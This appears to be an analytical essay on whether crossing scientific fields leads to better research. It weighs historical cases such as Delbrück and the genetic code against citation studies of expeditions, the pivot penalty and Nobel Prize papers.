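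Delbrück's taste for simple laws also misled him in a smaller case. Around 1940 he heard about bacteria that could detect a 10% difference in brightness, whether the light was faint or a billion times stronger. He thought only a very simple and general mechanism could work over such a range, and later had his first graduate student at Caltech study the effect. The original experiments turned out to be wrong, and the range was only about a hundredfold. Delbrück concluded that a simple law in biology may come from a simple physical cause, or from a collection of complicated tricks that evolved because the result was useful.

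The search for the genetic code is a clearer example. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* recounts that George Gamow, a physicist who had worked on the Big Bang, wrote to Watson and Crick soon after they published the double helix. The problem was how a sequence of four kinds of DNA base could specify the 20 kinds of amino acid in proteins. Gamow noticed diamond-shaped gaps in the helix, each with four bases at its corners, and suggested that each kind of gap holds one kind of amino acid. The two bases across the middle must pair with each other. If order doesn't matter, they have 2 possible combinations and the other two bases have 10, which gives 2 × 10 = 20 kinds of gap, the same as the number of amino acids.

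The match was a coincidence. In Gamow's scheme, neighboring gaps share bases, so some amino acids could never appear next to each other. The sequence of the protein insulin, which the biochemist Frederick Sanger was then working out, contained pairs that the scheme did not allow. In 1957 Sydney Brenner showed that no code with overlapping triplets of bases could work.

Crick made a similar mistake the same year. He and two colleagues proposed a code in which a cell could read the triplets without marks showing where each one begins. Such a code must exclude the 4 of the 64 possible triplets that repeat a single base, such as AAA. The other 60 fall into groups of three that are rotations of each other, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, and the code can use only one from each group, which again gives 20. But in 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei found that a triplet of one repeated base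 does specify an amino acid. In the real code, 61 triplets specify the 20 amino acids, with from one to six triplets for each.

Sanger is the best counterexample to the idea that one has to come from outside the field. He trained as a biochemist in Cambridge, stayed there, and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry twice, in 1958 for the structure of insulin and in 1980 for a method of reading DNA sequences. He shared the second prize with Walter Gilbert, a former theoretical physicist who had helped isolate the repressor predicted by the operon theory. The two had developed different methods at about the same time, and for years researchers mostly used Sanger's. Sanger did move from proteins to DNA, but that counts as crossing fields only if one defines them narrowly.

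Chemists did much of the other founding work. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* credits the revolution in molecular biology to two groups that hardly exchanged information, one led by Delbrück and the other, a group of chemists, led by Arthur Kornberg.

### What physics contributed

Historians disagree about how much of molecular biology came from physics. Much of the dispute concerns *What Is Life?*, a 1944 book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Schrödinger argued that chromosomes contain a "code-script" for the whole organism, and used Delbrück's 1935 work to explain how a molecule could be stable enough to carry it. According to *Biophysics*, many of the book's readers were physicists and physical chemists who were tired of war work and wanted something new to do.

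*“Molecular Biology”—Pleonasm or Denotation for a Discipline of Its Own?* reports that many of the field's founders, including Watson, Crick and Delbrück, acknowledged a debt to Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*, and that many said it played an important role in their turn to biology. It also quotes historians who suspect a founding myth, in which scientists in a new field claimed famous predecessors. In their view, the scientists who wrote the early histories concentrated on groups that were easy to identify and exaggerated the importance of theoretical physics.

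Delbrück's case supports the skeptics. By 1944 he had been working on phages for about seven years, and he told Harding that the book came as a total surprise. It can't have drawn him into biology, though it may have made his work better known. *Deep Reads* also points out that the book never mentions phages, which many of the physicists went on to study. Max Perutz, the chemist who led Crick's research group, later wrote that the true parts of the book weren't original and that most of the original parts were known to be wrong at the time.

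But a book can draw people into a field even if its science is poor. Some of the founders said this one made them want to understand the gene, and there's little reason to doubt them. It gave them a problem to work on, but they had to find the techniques elsewhere.

Delbrück thought physics had contributed immensely to biology's techniques, including X-ray methods, radioactive tracers and the centrifuge, but not that much to its concepts. The asteroid paper fits this pattern, since a measuring technique moved between fields that shared no theory.

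Physics may also have lent biology its authority. Keller (1990) subtitles *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology* "a history of cognitive and political synergy", which refers to both ideas and influence. Physicists had enormous prestige after the war, and a biologist with a background in physics could probably get money, students and attention more easily than one without. Delbrück had offers from Illinois, Cold Spring Harbor, Caltech and Manchester soon after the war, though it's hard to know how much these were due to his being a physicist and how much to his results.

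According to step 2 of the argument, crossing fields works because their problems and methods connect. If prestige explains part of the physicists' success, judging by their careers would overstate how much those connections helped. The fluctuation test itself isn't vulnerable to this objection, because anyone could repeat the experiment and check the mathematics, but prestige may still have contributed to the fame of the people who did it.

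### The physicists who achieved little

Famous examples can't show how often changing fields succeeds. Works in Progress opens with a draper who was the first to see bacteria and a musician who discovered Uranus, but doesn't estimate how many drapers and musicians tried science and found nothing. It also reports that, of about 200 winners of five prizes in neuroscience and computing, 18 had prize citations that connected AI with brain science, and 14 of those 18 had at least partly interdisciplinary training. But these 18 won prizes for connecting two fields, so it's hardly surprising that most of them had studied more than one. The count also leaves out people with the same training who won no prize.

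We lack a count of how many physicists moved into biology. Delbrück told Harding that "hundreds of physicists" had come to him with a technique and asked for an interesting problem in biology. This was his impression in old age, not a count, and many of them may never have made the move. But if even a fraction did, the few famous names are a small part of the group.

Biographies of physicists who made major discoveries in biology can't show whether moving helped without a count of all the physicists who moved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 physicists who moved made major discoveries, and that 1% of biologists did. The physicists' success rate would be 2% if 300 had moved, which is better than the biologists' rate, but 0.7% if 900 had moved, which is worse. Even with the right total, this comparison would be inconclusive, because physicists who won Rockefeller fellowships were probably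 more talented than the average biologist. The best comparison would be with equally promising physicists who stayed in physics.

Someone could make such a count by listing everyone who earned a physics doctorate between, say, 1930 and 1955, and finding out what each did next. The list would have to start from doctorates rather than biology papers, because a physicist who spent three years learning genetics, made no progress and went back to physics may never have published a biology paper.

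## Researchers who leave their own field

Publication databases link each paper to its authors' earlier work, so they can be used to track scientists across all of science who try a new field. Two teams have used such data and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, found that surprising successes come most often from scientists who publish for an audience in a distant field. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their papers have.

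Most studies of reference lists track whether knowledge crosses fields, but these two come closer to tracking whether researchers do.

### Predicting next year's papers

Shi and Evans analyzed 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. Uzzi and colleagues compared real reference lists with scrambled ones, but Shi and Evans built a model that forecasts which combinations scientists will publish the following year. They call a paper surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability.

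They describe each paper by its contents, the combination of keywords it has, and its contexts, the combination of journals it cites. For biomedical papers, the keywords are standard terms for diseases, chemicals and methods that librarians assign.

The model gives each keyword or journal a position, written as a list of probabilities that add up to 1. Each probability belongs to one area of a map that the model learns from past papers, and the areas turn out to resemble scientific fields. Each item also has a popularity, because scientists use some terms and journals much more than others. The model then estimates how many papers will combine a set of items:

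expected papers = closeness of the items × their popularities, multiplied together

closeness = sum over all areas of (the items' probabilities in that area, multiplied together)

Suppose a map has only two areas (the numbers here are invented). Journals A and B have the positions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), so both belong mostly to the first area. Journal C, at (0.1, 0.9), belongs mostly to the second. The closeness of A and B is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and that of A and C is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the three journals are equally popular, the model predicts that about four times as many papers will cite A and B together as A and C. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of closeness, which is 0.30 for A and B and 1.71 for A and C.

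To forecast 2009, Shi and Evans fitted the positions to all papers up to 2008 and let them change slightly from year to year. They tested the forecasts on 10,000 randomly drawn pairs, each with a real combination and a random one of the same size, by checking which the model rated as more likely. It picked the real one 98% of the time for biomedical keywords and 99% of the time for the journals that biomedical papers cite. The lowest figure was 83%, for the technology classes that patents cite. This is a fairly easy test because random sets of keywords are often nonsense, and Shi and Evans acknowledge that it isn't the same as predicting all the papers that scientists publish. The model is probably still good enough to sort papers from ordinary to strange.

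In this study, a hit is a paper among the 10% most cited of its year, so a random paper has a 10% chance of being one. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contents were about twice as likely to be hits, and those with the most surprising contexts about four times as likely. Papers that were highly surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, and nearly half of them were hits. The differences were larger when a hit was defined as the top 1%.

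How surprising a paper's contents are is almost unrelated to how surprising its contexts are. A 1985 paper on Fura-2, a dye that glows and binds to calcium, ranks in the 99th percentile for both and has more than 16,000 citations. A 1997 paper on software for searching protein and DNA databases ranks in the 97th percentile for contexts but only the 15th for contents. It gave biologists a tool from computer science rather than a surprising biomedical discovery, and it became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time.

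Nobel Prize papers don't follow the general pattern. Shi and Evans took the most cited paper of each laureate in physiology or medicine and found that these papers had high content novelty but lower-than-average context novelty, meaning that they combined content in unexpected ways but cited a familiar mix of journals. Shi and Evans attribute this to the disciplinary communities that award the prizes, which they think undervalue work that crosses disciplines. It may also be that the prize committees are right and citations overvalue tools that many fields can use. Either way, the finding is a problem for step 1 of the argument, because the best-known sign of top performance in biomedicine goes with a fairly ordinary mix of journals.

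The fivefold figure is probably somewhat too high, for two reasons. First, papers that cite many journals tend to look more surprising, because adding a journal to a list multiplies every term in the sum by a number no larger than 1 and so can never raise the list's closeness. Papers with long reference lists also collect more citations anyway. Second, the hit rates don't account for differences between fields within biomedicine. When Boyack and Klavans corrected the same flaw in the study by Uzzi and colleagues, the advantage of unusual papers shrank.

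### Expeditions to a distant audience

Shi and Evans then looked at who writes the surprising papers. A scientist may have had an unusual career, or a team may bring together people with unusual backgrounds. A team may also take what it knows to a distant audience, which Shi and Evans call an expedition. They measure it by comparing the journal where the paper appears with all the journals where its authors have published:

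expedition novelty = average over the authors' journals of (1 − closeness of that journal to the new paper's journal)

If the authors have published in journals A and B from the example above, a new paper in C scores 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 against A and 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 against B, an average of 0.78. A new paper in A would score 0.22.

For biomedical papers, the hit rate rose gradually with the novelty of the authors' careers and of the team. It rose faster with expedition novelty, which measures how surprising it is for a team to move into the paper's area. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Expeditions were associated with more hits even when the team and its members' careers were ordinary. The association was stronger in physics and absent in patents. Shi and Evans think it is absent in patents because inventors move between areas so freely that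 a distant move is no longer a useful signal about an invention.

This definition of an expedition can also give high scores to scientists who publish in general journals like *Science* without leaving their field. These journals publish work from every field, so their positions are probably spread over many areas of the map. Suppose a map has five areas, and *Science* has a probability of 0.2 in each, while a specialist journal has 0.9 in its own area and 0.025 in each of the others. Cell biologists who publish in another cell biology journal score 0.19, and those who publish in a specialist journal of a distant field score 0.95. If they publish in *Science*, they score 0.80, even if all their readers are cell biologists.

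Papers in general journals collect many citations, so some of the 3.5-fold advantage may come from the prestige of those journals. The results for physics and patents are consistent with this. The physics papers come from 12 journals of the American Physical Society, two of which, *Physical Review Letters* and *Reviews of Modern Physics*, are prestigious and cover all of physics. Expeditions within this set go at most from one branch of physics to another, yet the association was stronger there than in biomedicine. Patents don't appear in journals, and they showed no association. This explanation is only an inference from the formula, but one could check it by rerunning the analysis without the general journals.

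### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues ignore where a paper appears and look only at what it cites. They count how often the new paper cites each journal, and how often the same author's papers from the previous three years cited each journal, and compare the two lists:

pivot size = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists

Suppose an author's recent papers cited a geology journal 30 times and a palaeontology journal 40 times, and the new paper cites the palaeontology journal 3 times and a nuclear chemistry journal 4 times (again, invented numbers). With the journals in that order, the lists are (30, 40, 0) and (0, 3, 4). The cosine is

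(30 × 0 + 40 × 3 + 0 × 4) ÷ (√(30² + 40²) × √(3² + 4²)) = 120 ÷ (50 × 5) = 0.48

so the pivot size is 0.52. It would be 0 if the new paper cited geology and palaeontology in the old proportions, and 1 if it cited only nuclear chemistry. When a paper has several authors, its pivot size is the average of theirs.

The main results cover 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.72 million US patents. A hit is a paper in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. The table compares papers at the two ends of the scale. The share of papers counted as an end varies between rows, from 5% to 10% for the citation measures.

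| | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Share that became hits (top 5%) | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Average citations, compared with the field and year | about 30% above | about 55% below |
| Average rank by citations | 58th percentile | 36th percentile |
| Presence among the top 0.1%, compared with an even spread | 91% higher | 73% lower |
| Share that cite mostly conventional journal pairs | 79% | 27–30% |
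| Preprints that became published articles within five years | nearly all | about two-thirds |

Large pivots do worst among the top 0.1% of papers, the level that matters most for the argument. If pivot size made no difference, each tenth of papers would supply 100 of every 1,000 papers at that level. The tenth with the smallest pivots supplied 191, and the tenth with the largest supplied 27. The disadvantage of large pivots grows with the cut-off, from about threefold at the top 10% to about sevenfold at the top 0.1%. If moving far from one's earlier work were a gamble that usually fails but occasionally succeeds enormously, the disadvantage should shrink at the higher cut-off.

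Papers that make large pivots often cite the unusual pairs of journals found in hit papers, but they lack the conventional base that hits usually also have. The missing base explains only part of the penalty for large pivots. In the data from Uzzi and colleagues, papers with unusual pairs and a less conventional base still became hits about as often as the average paper, more than twice the rate for the largest pivots. When Hill and colleagues adjusted for both measures in a regression, a substantial penalty remained.

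A short reference list can make a pivot look large by accident, so Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with higher minimum lengths. In a sample of about 1.3 million papers, the estimated hit rate fell by about 7 percentage points as the pivot rose from 0 to 1. The drop was the same size when they kept only papers with at least 50 references. Because those papers have higher hit rates overall, the drop cut their chance of a hit by about half, compared with three-quarters in the full sample.

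Impact fell as pivot size grew in 93.5% of 153 fields, and the ten exceptions contain only 0.18% of papers. Several of the exceptions are art fields, where books matter more than journals, or small branches of computer science. In those branches, the database counts each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, which makes researchers look as if they have moved. The penalty for larger pivots has grown steeper over time in 88% of fields.

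Researchers can make a large pivot without changing fields, though. Papers in the author's usual fields have an average pivot of about 0.5, and papers in a broad field that is new to the author average about 0.7. Hill and colleagues estimate that this difference goes with a fall of about 2 percentage points in the hit rate in recent years. Since the average hit rate is 5%, that's a 40% lower chance of a hit. Their article sometimes labels percentage-point changes in the hit rate as percentages, which makes those effects look much smaller than they are.

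### Whether moving causes the penalty

Researchers who move far may differ from those who stay, and some may leave because their work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore compared each author's papers only with that author's other papers, as Leahey and colleagues had done. Papers with larger pivots still did worse than those with smaller ones.

The results in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* support the same conclusion. For a given biomedical researcher, a one-standard-deviation increase in specialization was associated with 25.7% more impact per paper. The gain shrank with experience but never became a loss.

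Comparing papers by the same person can't rule out that people move when their ideas run out. Retractions help here because they give scientists who were building on the withdrawn paper a reason to change direction that is unrelated to their own talent. Hill and colleagues started with 13,455 retracted papers and found 164,988 authors who had cited one of them before the retraction, including 18,505 who had cited it at least twice. They left out anyone who wrote a retracted paper, because the retraction would harm those people directly. They compared the affected authors with 162,793 others who had cited different papers from the same journals and years and had published at a similar rate. After the retractions, the affected authors made larger pivots than the comparison group, and their hit rate fell.

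This is the best evidence that moving itself lowers impact, but a retraction can also directly hurt researchers who relied on the paper, for example by making readers doubt those researchers' earlier results. People who leave because work they relied on was retracted may also have no particular field in mind. In contrast, Sutton linked chromosomes to heredity because he had noticed a match between two fields, and step 2 is about moves of that kind.

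The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to a new subject. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. These were too new to judge by citations, so Hill's team rated each paper by the share of its journal's past articles that had reached the top 5%. The penalty appeared among the COVID-19 papers too, in large and small teams, in teams with and without new co-authors, and in work with and without a grant.

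The pattern was less general among COVID-19 papers, though. In 59.5% of 111 fields, these papers had less impact the further researchers moved from their earlier work, compared with 89.5% of fields for other papers from 2020. The COVID-19 estimates are noisier because there are fewer papers in each field, and that alone would push the share toward half. But moving may also reduce impact less when a problem is new to everyone and there are few established experts to compete with.

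*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports a similar pattern in machine learning, where researchers who persisted with their earlier lines of work during the rise of deep learning faced a penalty that built up gradually over a decade. This shows that staying put can hurt researchers when their field is changing, but not that moving to another field helps, because adapting here meant changing methods within one field.

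### An outside review, and moves that pay off later

The Unjournal, which organizes public evaluations of research, asked for a review of an earlier version of the pivot article. Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarize the review in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The only evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the results, but was concerned that the article under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also thought that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer could explain some of the findings, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

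When Hill and colleagues recalculated pivot size with 154 fields in place of about 40,000 journals, only 5% of papers had a pivot above 0.5, but the penalty remained. They also found a similar penalty whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years. Ten years may be too short for the most unusual work, since Wang and colleagues found that papers with first-time journal pairs were still gaining on others after 14 years. Still, delayed citations seem unlikely to close a gap of more than three to one. They could more easily explain some of the increase in the penalty over time, because recent papers have had fewer years to collect citations.

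The concern about journal preferences is harder to dismiss. The COVID-19 test measures a paper's impact by the journal that published it, so if editors have become warier of newcomers, newcomers' papers would seem to have less impact. Even the citation results depend partly on editors, because papers in less prominent journals have fewer readers.

The evaluator's most important point is that pivot size can miss the benefits of changing fields because it covers only one paper at a time. All the difficulty of learning a new area falls on the first paper there. Once the author has cited the new literature for three years, further papers in the area count as small pivots, and any hits among them are grouped with the work of researchers who seem to have stayed in their field. The fluctuation test, for example, would probably count as a small pivot for Max Delbrück, because he had already been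 working on phages for about six years.

Hill and colleagues also measured pivots against everything an author had published before, and the penalty remained. That suggests the problem isn't confined to the first few years after a move. But the journals a researcher has cited over a full career also come to include the new field's, so this check only partly answers the objection. A better check would follow people for 10 or 20 years after a large pivot and compare their total output with that of similar people who never made one.

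### Why the two studies can both be right

Expedition novelty and pivot size sound like the same thing, but a paper can score high on one and low on the other.

| | Cites journals its authors usually cite | Cites journals new to its authors |
|---|---|---|
| Appears near the authors' home field | Ordinary paper | Pivot without an expedition |
| Appears far from the authors' home field | Expedition without a pivot | Expedition and pivot |

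Suppose nuclear chemists measure a rare metal in rock samples and publish the result in a palaeontology journal, citing mostly the measurement literature they already know. They have made a long expedition but only a small pivot, because they are using knowledge they have mastered. A geologist who spends a year reading nuclear chemistry and then uses that new knowledge in a paper for their usual geology journal has made a large pivot without an expedition.

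If this explains the difference between the two headlines, teams do well when they take familiar knowledge to a distant problem and badly when they have to rely on unfamiliar knowledge. The asteroid paper fits, because Asaro and Michel already knew their technique thoroughly. Delbrück's opinion that physicists with a technique and no problem were mostly unsuccessful fits less well, although those physicists were looking for a problem, while the asteroid team already had one.

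This reconciliation is an inference, because neither team reports the other's measure for its own papers. One result from Shi and Evans also counts against it: scientists cite journals close to the one they publish in about 500% more intensively than distant ones. A team that publishes in a distant journal will therefore usually cite that journal's literature, which is new to the team unless it has been reading it for a while. So long expeditions should usually come with fairly large pivots, and expeditions without pivots may be rare. If they are, they could still have a high hit rate, but they couldn't account for most expeditions.

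Time may explain more of the difference between the two studies. Expedition novelty counts every journal where a paper's authors have published, and gives each journal the same weight however many of their papers it carried. Delbrück's early physics papers would keep raising his score long after he had become an expert on phages. Some of the long expeditions are therefore probably by people who moved years ago and have since learned the new field. The pivot measure mostly counts these people as staying in place. If so, both studies indicate that people do well in a new field once they know it, but only the pivot study shows how much their work suffers while they are learning it.

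The studies also differ in method, which could matter just as much. Shi and Evans rank papers against everything in biomedicine from the same year, while Hill and colleagues rank them within their field. With Shi and Evans's method, a move toward a heavily cited subject looks like a success. Shi and Evans also measured the impact of papers published up to 2000, before some of the growth in the pivot penalty. The quickest way to find out how much each difference matters would be to calculate both scores for the same papers and compare hit rates in the four cells of the table.

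### Attempts that end before publication

Like the studies of reference lists, these two leave out projects that never produced a published paper, as Shi and Evans acknowledge. The most surprising expeditions are 3.5 times as likely to be hits, but that advantage would disappear if attempted expeditions led to published papers only about 29% (1/3.5) as often as ordinary projects. For example, if 80% of ordinary projects end in a paper, the advantage would disappear when only about 23% of expeditions do.

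Nobody knows how many pivots never get published, but preprints give some idea. Hill and colleagues followed 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 and found that nearly all of those with the smallest pivots became published articles, against two-thirds of those with the largest. Counting the unpublished third would cut the hit rate of the largest pivots by one-third, from 2.2% to about 1.5%. The supplement to their article gives the cut as about two-thirds, which must be a slip. If expeditions lost the same share, their advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 2.3 times. The real loss is bigger, and could be much bigger, because preprints don't include projects that were abandoned before there was a finished paper.

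### Contests, and what happens when a leader dies

Scientific contests avoid part of this problem because the losing entries are on record. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted online with a prize for the best solution. More than 12,000 scientists took part. The further a problem was from a solver's field of expertise, the more likely the solver was to win.

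This is direct evidence, independent of citations, that people can solve problems outside their own field, but the conditions were favorable. A company had already defined the problem and would check whether a solution worked, so an outsider didn't have to learn which questions matter in the field or persuade reviewers there. Companies also tend to post problems that their own specialists couldn't solve, which excludes the ones where specialists have the advantage. People also choose which problems to try, and an outsider probably enters because they already know a method that might work, so entering was a kind of expedition with a small pivot. People who looked at a problem and had no idea how to solve it mostly didn't enter, so even this record leaves out some failures.

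Outsiders may also stay away from a field because of the people who lead it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited and drew on different earlier work, and many of their authors were new to the field.

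The timing of the deaths did not depend on the newcomers, so this is unusually good evidence that something had been keeping capable people out. It also makes the pivot penalty harder to interpret. If a field is hard to enter while its leaders are in place, some of the low impact of large pivots reflects how the field receives newcomers rather than the quality of their work. For step 2, this means real connections between fields can go unused for years.

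However, the study doesn't show how distant an outsider's original field can be. Its fields are small groups of closely related papers in the life sciences, so an outsider may be a molecular biologist who had been working on a different protein. It also compares newcomers' papers with other papers in the field, while Hill and colleagues compare each researcher's papers with their own earlier work. Someone could write one of the best papers in a new field and still have had better odds of a hit in their old one.

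### Changing fields at the start of a career

If changing fields hurts researchers mainly because they give up expertise and reputation, those who move early should lose least. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, tested this with all 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large public research university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between the two subjects by comparing the wording of research abstracts in each.

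The university admitted 15% of applicants overall. After adjusting for grades, test scores, the rank of the applicant's undergraduate institution and other factors, an average-sized move between fields was associated with a chance of admission 0.8 percentage points lower, about the same drop as for a grade average 0.06 points lower on a 4-point scale. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty, although this wasn't statistically significant with the main measure of distance.

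Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized move graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time. They published about as many papers as the others, and their papers received about as many citations. They were no more likely to be in the top 20% of their cohort for citations, on any of Xiang and colleagues' three measures of distance.

Early movers take longer to graduate, but once they have a place they seem to do about as well as everyone else. This is much milder than the pivot penalty for established researchers, which fits the idea that people lose more by moving after they have specialized. But the students who got in despite changing subjects had met a slightly higher admission standard, and they may have been stronger in ways that don't show up in grades. Many of the moves were also short. Even among the applicants who moved furthest, the most common move was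 from physics to astronomy. The top 20% of a cohort of doctoral students is also a much less selective group than the top 0.1% of papers, so the study can't show whether early movers are more or less likely to make major discoveries.

*Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* compares the 10% of scientists who publish the most with everyone else at each stage of their careers. The top 10% switched topics less often than others for roughly the first 12 years, and more often after that. Scientists who keep switching early may be having trouble finding a subject they can do good work in. Established scientists can more safely try something new, so their late switches could as easily be a result of success as a cause of it.

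## Whether the best scientists cross fields systematically

Step 1 of the argument is that the best research joins fields more than ordinary research does. Many people who make the argument mean something stronger, that top scientists normally work by crossing fields. For that to be true, much of the best work would have to cross fields, and the best scientists would have to do so more often than colleagues who achieved less.

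### Where the hits come from

In the data from Uzzi and colleagues, papers that cite mostly familiar journal pairs and a few atypical ones have the highest hit rate but supply only about one hit in eight. That estimate depends on how many papers have this mix, which the published figure leaves slightly ambiguous. Its caption gives the sizes of the four groups by bar color (6.7%, 23%, 26% and 44%) without naming the groups. Conventional papers are half of all papers by definition, so 6.7% and 44% must belong to the same half. If that were the less conventional half, conventional papers would include atypical pairs far more often than unconventional papers do, which is hard to believe. So 6.7% of papers most likely have the successful mix. With that share, the four groups together supply 5.03 hits per 100 papers, very close to the 5 that the definition of a hit requires.

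Multiplying each group's size by its hit rate shows where the hits come from:

| Median conventionality | Tail novelty | Share of all papers | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 6.7% | 12% |
| High | No | 44% | 51% |
| Low | Yes | 26% | 28% |
| Low | No | 23% | 9% |

Half of all hits cite mostly familiar pairs and have no unusual tail. Papers with an unusual tail make up 33% of all papers and 40% of hits, so they are about 35% more likely to be hits than papers without one (6.1 in 100 against 4.5). Of papers with the most successful mix, 9 in 100 are hits. That rate would have to rise to about 37 in 100 for the mix to supply half of all hits without becoming more common.

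Uzzi and colleagues found similar patterns when they counted only the top 1% of papers as hits, so a somewhat stricter cut-off probably wouldn't change the result much.

### Which fields Nobel Prize papers influenced

Nobel committees select far fewer papers than any of these cut-offs. In *A Nobel opportunity for interdisciplinarity*, Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2018) studied 108 papers behind prizes awarded between 1995 and 2017 (40 in physics, 43 in chemistry and 25 in physiology or medicine). They recorded the fields of all 59,305 papers that cited the prize-winning papers.

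Of the 108 papers, 60 attracted very little interest outside the field of the prize. One of these, a 1985 paper on the role of a papillomavirus in cancer, led to Harald zur Hausen's 2008 medicine prize. Only 41 of its 1,134 citations came from outside the life sciences. Another 35 had a big impact in the field of the prize and at least one other. The remaining 13 all won chemistry prizes but had little impact in chemistry. For example, a 1986 paper on cell receptors received 832 of its 984 citations from the life sciences and 17 from chemistry journals.

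So about a third of these papers clearly influenced more than one field. The 13 chemistry papers are harder to count, because a biology paper that wins a chemistry prize may have influenced only biology. The study also measures where a discovery's influence went, whereas step 1 is about where its ideas came from. A result produced entirely within one field can be useful in several others. Shi and Evans looked at the sources and found that the best-known papers of medicine laureates cited a fairly ordinary mix of journals.

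Szell and colleagues placed Nobel-winning papers and the 10,000 most cited papers in a triangle with physics, chemistry and the life sciences at the corners, according to each paper's mix of citations. No Nobel-winning paper was in the region for work that influenced all three fields, or physics and the life sciences together, but 220 of the most cited papers were, on subjects such as artificial intelligence, network science, geology and quantum dots. They conclude that the Nobel Prize is out of step with current science.

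The missing prizes are weak evidence of this, because only 220 of the top 10,000 papers (2.2%) are in the region. If the committees had drawn 108 papers at random from the 10,000, they would have picked two or three from the region on average, with a 9% chance of picking none (0.978¹⁰⁸). Szell and colleagues call the result statistically unsurprising. Their comparison of the prizes is better evidence. Chemistry prizes went to papers that influenced physics or the life sciences, while most physics and nearly all medicine prizes went to papers whose influence stayed close to their own field.

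The top 10,000 papers are also useful because no committee chose them. Szell and colleagues scored how evenly each paper's citations were spread across fields, from 0 if they all came from one field to 1 if every field supplied the same number. Between 1970 and 2000, the yearly averages were roughly 0.14 to 0.18, although they rose steadily from the mid-1990s. Most of these papers therefore had their impact mainly in one field. Narrower categories make crossing fields look more common. For example, most of the life science prize papers had citations from both immunology and cell biology.

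The Nobel committees have since rewarded two of the subjects in the region, quantum dots with the 2023 chemistry prize and artificial neural networks with the 2024 physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton. Many computer scientists and physicists objected to the physics prize. Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2024), in *NERDS clarify AI’s Physics Nobel*, replied that it was a prize for physics, "not that it matters." A list of physics laureates would not show that either man had changed fields, but according to Works in Progress, Hopfield was a physicist who entered neuroscience in his forties, and Hinton was an experimental psychologist who moved into computer science.

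### The laureates' other interests

The physiologist and science historian Robert Root-Bernstein has studied Nobel laureates' hobbies since the 1990s. For *Arts Foster Scientific Success*, Root-Bernstein, Allen and colleagues (2008) read autobiographies, biographies and obituaries to find which arts and crafts Nobel laureates and members of the Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences practiced as adults. They compared these with a 1936 survey of Sigma Xi, a large scientific society, and a 1982 survey of the American public.

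According to Root-Bernstein's slides, the sample was 510 laureates, 4,406 Sigma Xi members and 4,250 members of the public. Laureates were twice as likely as a typical scientist to be photographers, 4 times as likely to be musicians, 17 times as likely to be artists and 25 times as likely to be writers. Priceonomics reports from the same study that members of the National Academy were 1.7 times as likely as the average scientist to have an artistic or craft hobby, members of the Royal Society 1.9 times and laureates 2.85 times. The average scientist was no more likely than the general public to have one.

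The main problem is that the information about famous scientists comes from biographers, who look for colorful details, while the ordinary scientists answered a survey. Root-Bernstein warns in Inside Science's *To Win a Nobel Prize in Science … Make Art?* (2018) that the data were collected in different ways and at different times, and that people who work several jobs to survive may have no time for hobbies.

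The largest ratios are the least reliable because they depend on small percentages of ordinary scientists. Laureates can be 25 times as likely to write only if at most 4% of ordinary scientists do. Suppose 25% of laureates' biographies and 1% of ordinary scientists mentioned writing, a ratio of 25. If the survey had missed another 4% of ordinary scientists who wrote, the true ratio would be 5.

Having a hobby is also different from working in a second field. James Allison, who shared the 2018 medicine prize, plays the harmonica in a blues band of cancer immunologists, but he isn't applying musical techniques to the central problem of immunology. Root-Bernstein's best example of a transfer is Max Planck, a concert-caliber musician. He says Planck developed quantum theory by applying the mathematics of vibrating strings to the energy of atoms. But physicists had long studied vibrating strings,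 and Planck could have learned the mathematics without playing an instrument.

Later work with his wife, Michele Root-Bernstein, addresses the question more directly. In PBS's *What many Nobel laureates have in common*, they describe collecting data on 773 laureates from 1901 to 2008, including winners in economics, literature and peace. The vast majority had studied more than one discipline, had serious hobbies and had changed fields. *A Statistical Study of Intra-Domain and Trans-Domain Polymathy among Nobel Laureates* (Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein, 2020) defines polymathy as "the productive pursuit of multiple endeavors" over a lifetime, so both a second science and painting count.

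"The vast majority" sounds less impressive next to the figures for ordinary scientists. Works in Progress reports that 55% of researchers in the 1960s published less than half of their papers in any single field, a share that fell to under 40% by the 2010s. The measure used for laureates is different, so the numbers can't be compared directly, but many of the laureates' less famous colleagues clearly worked in more than one field too.

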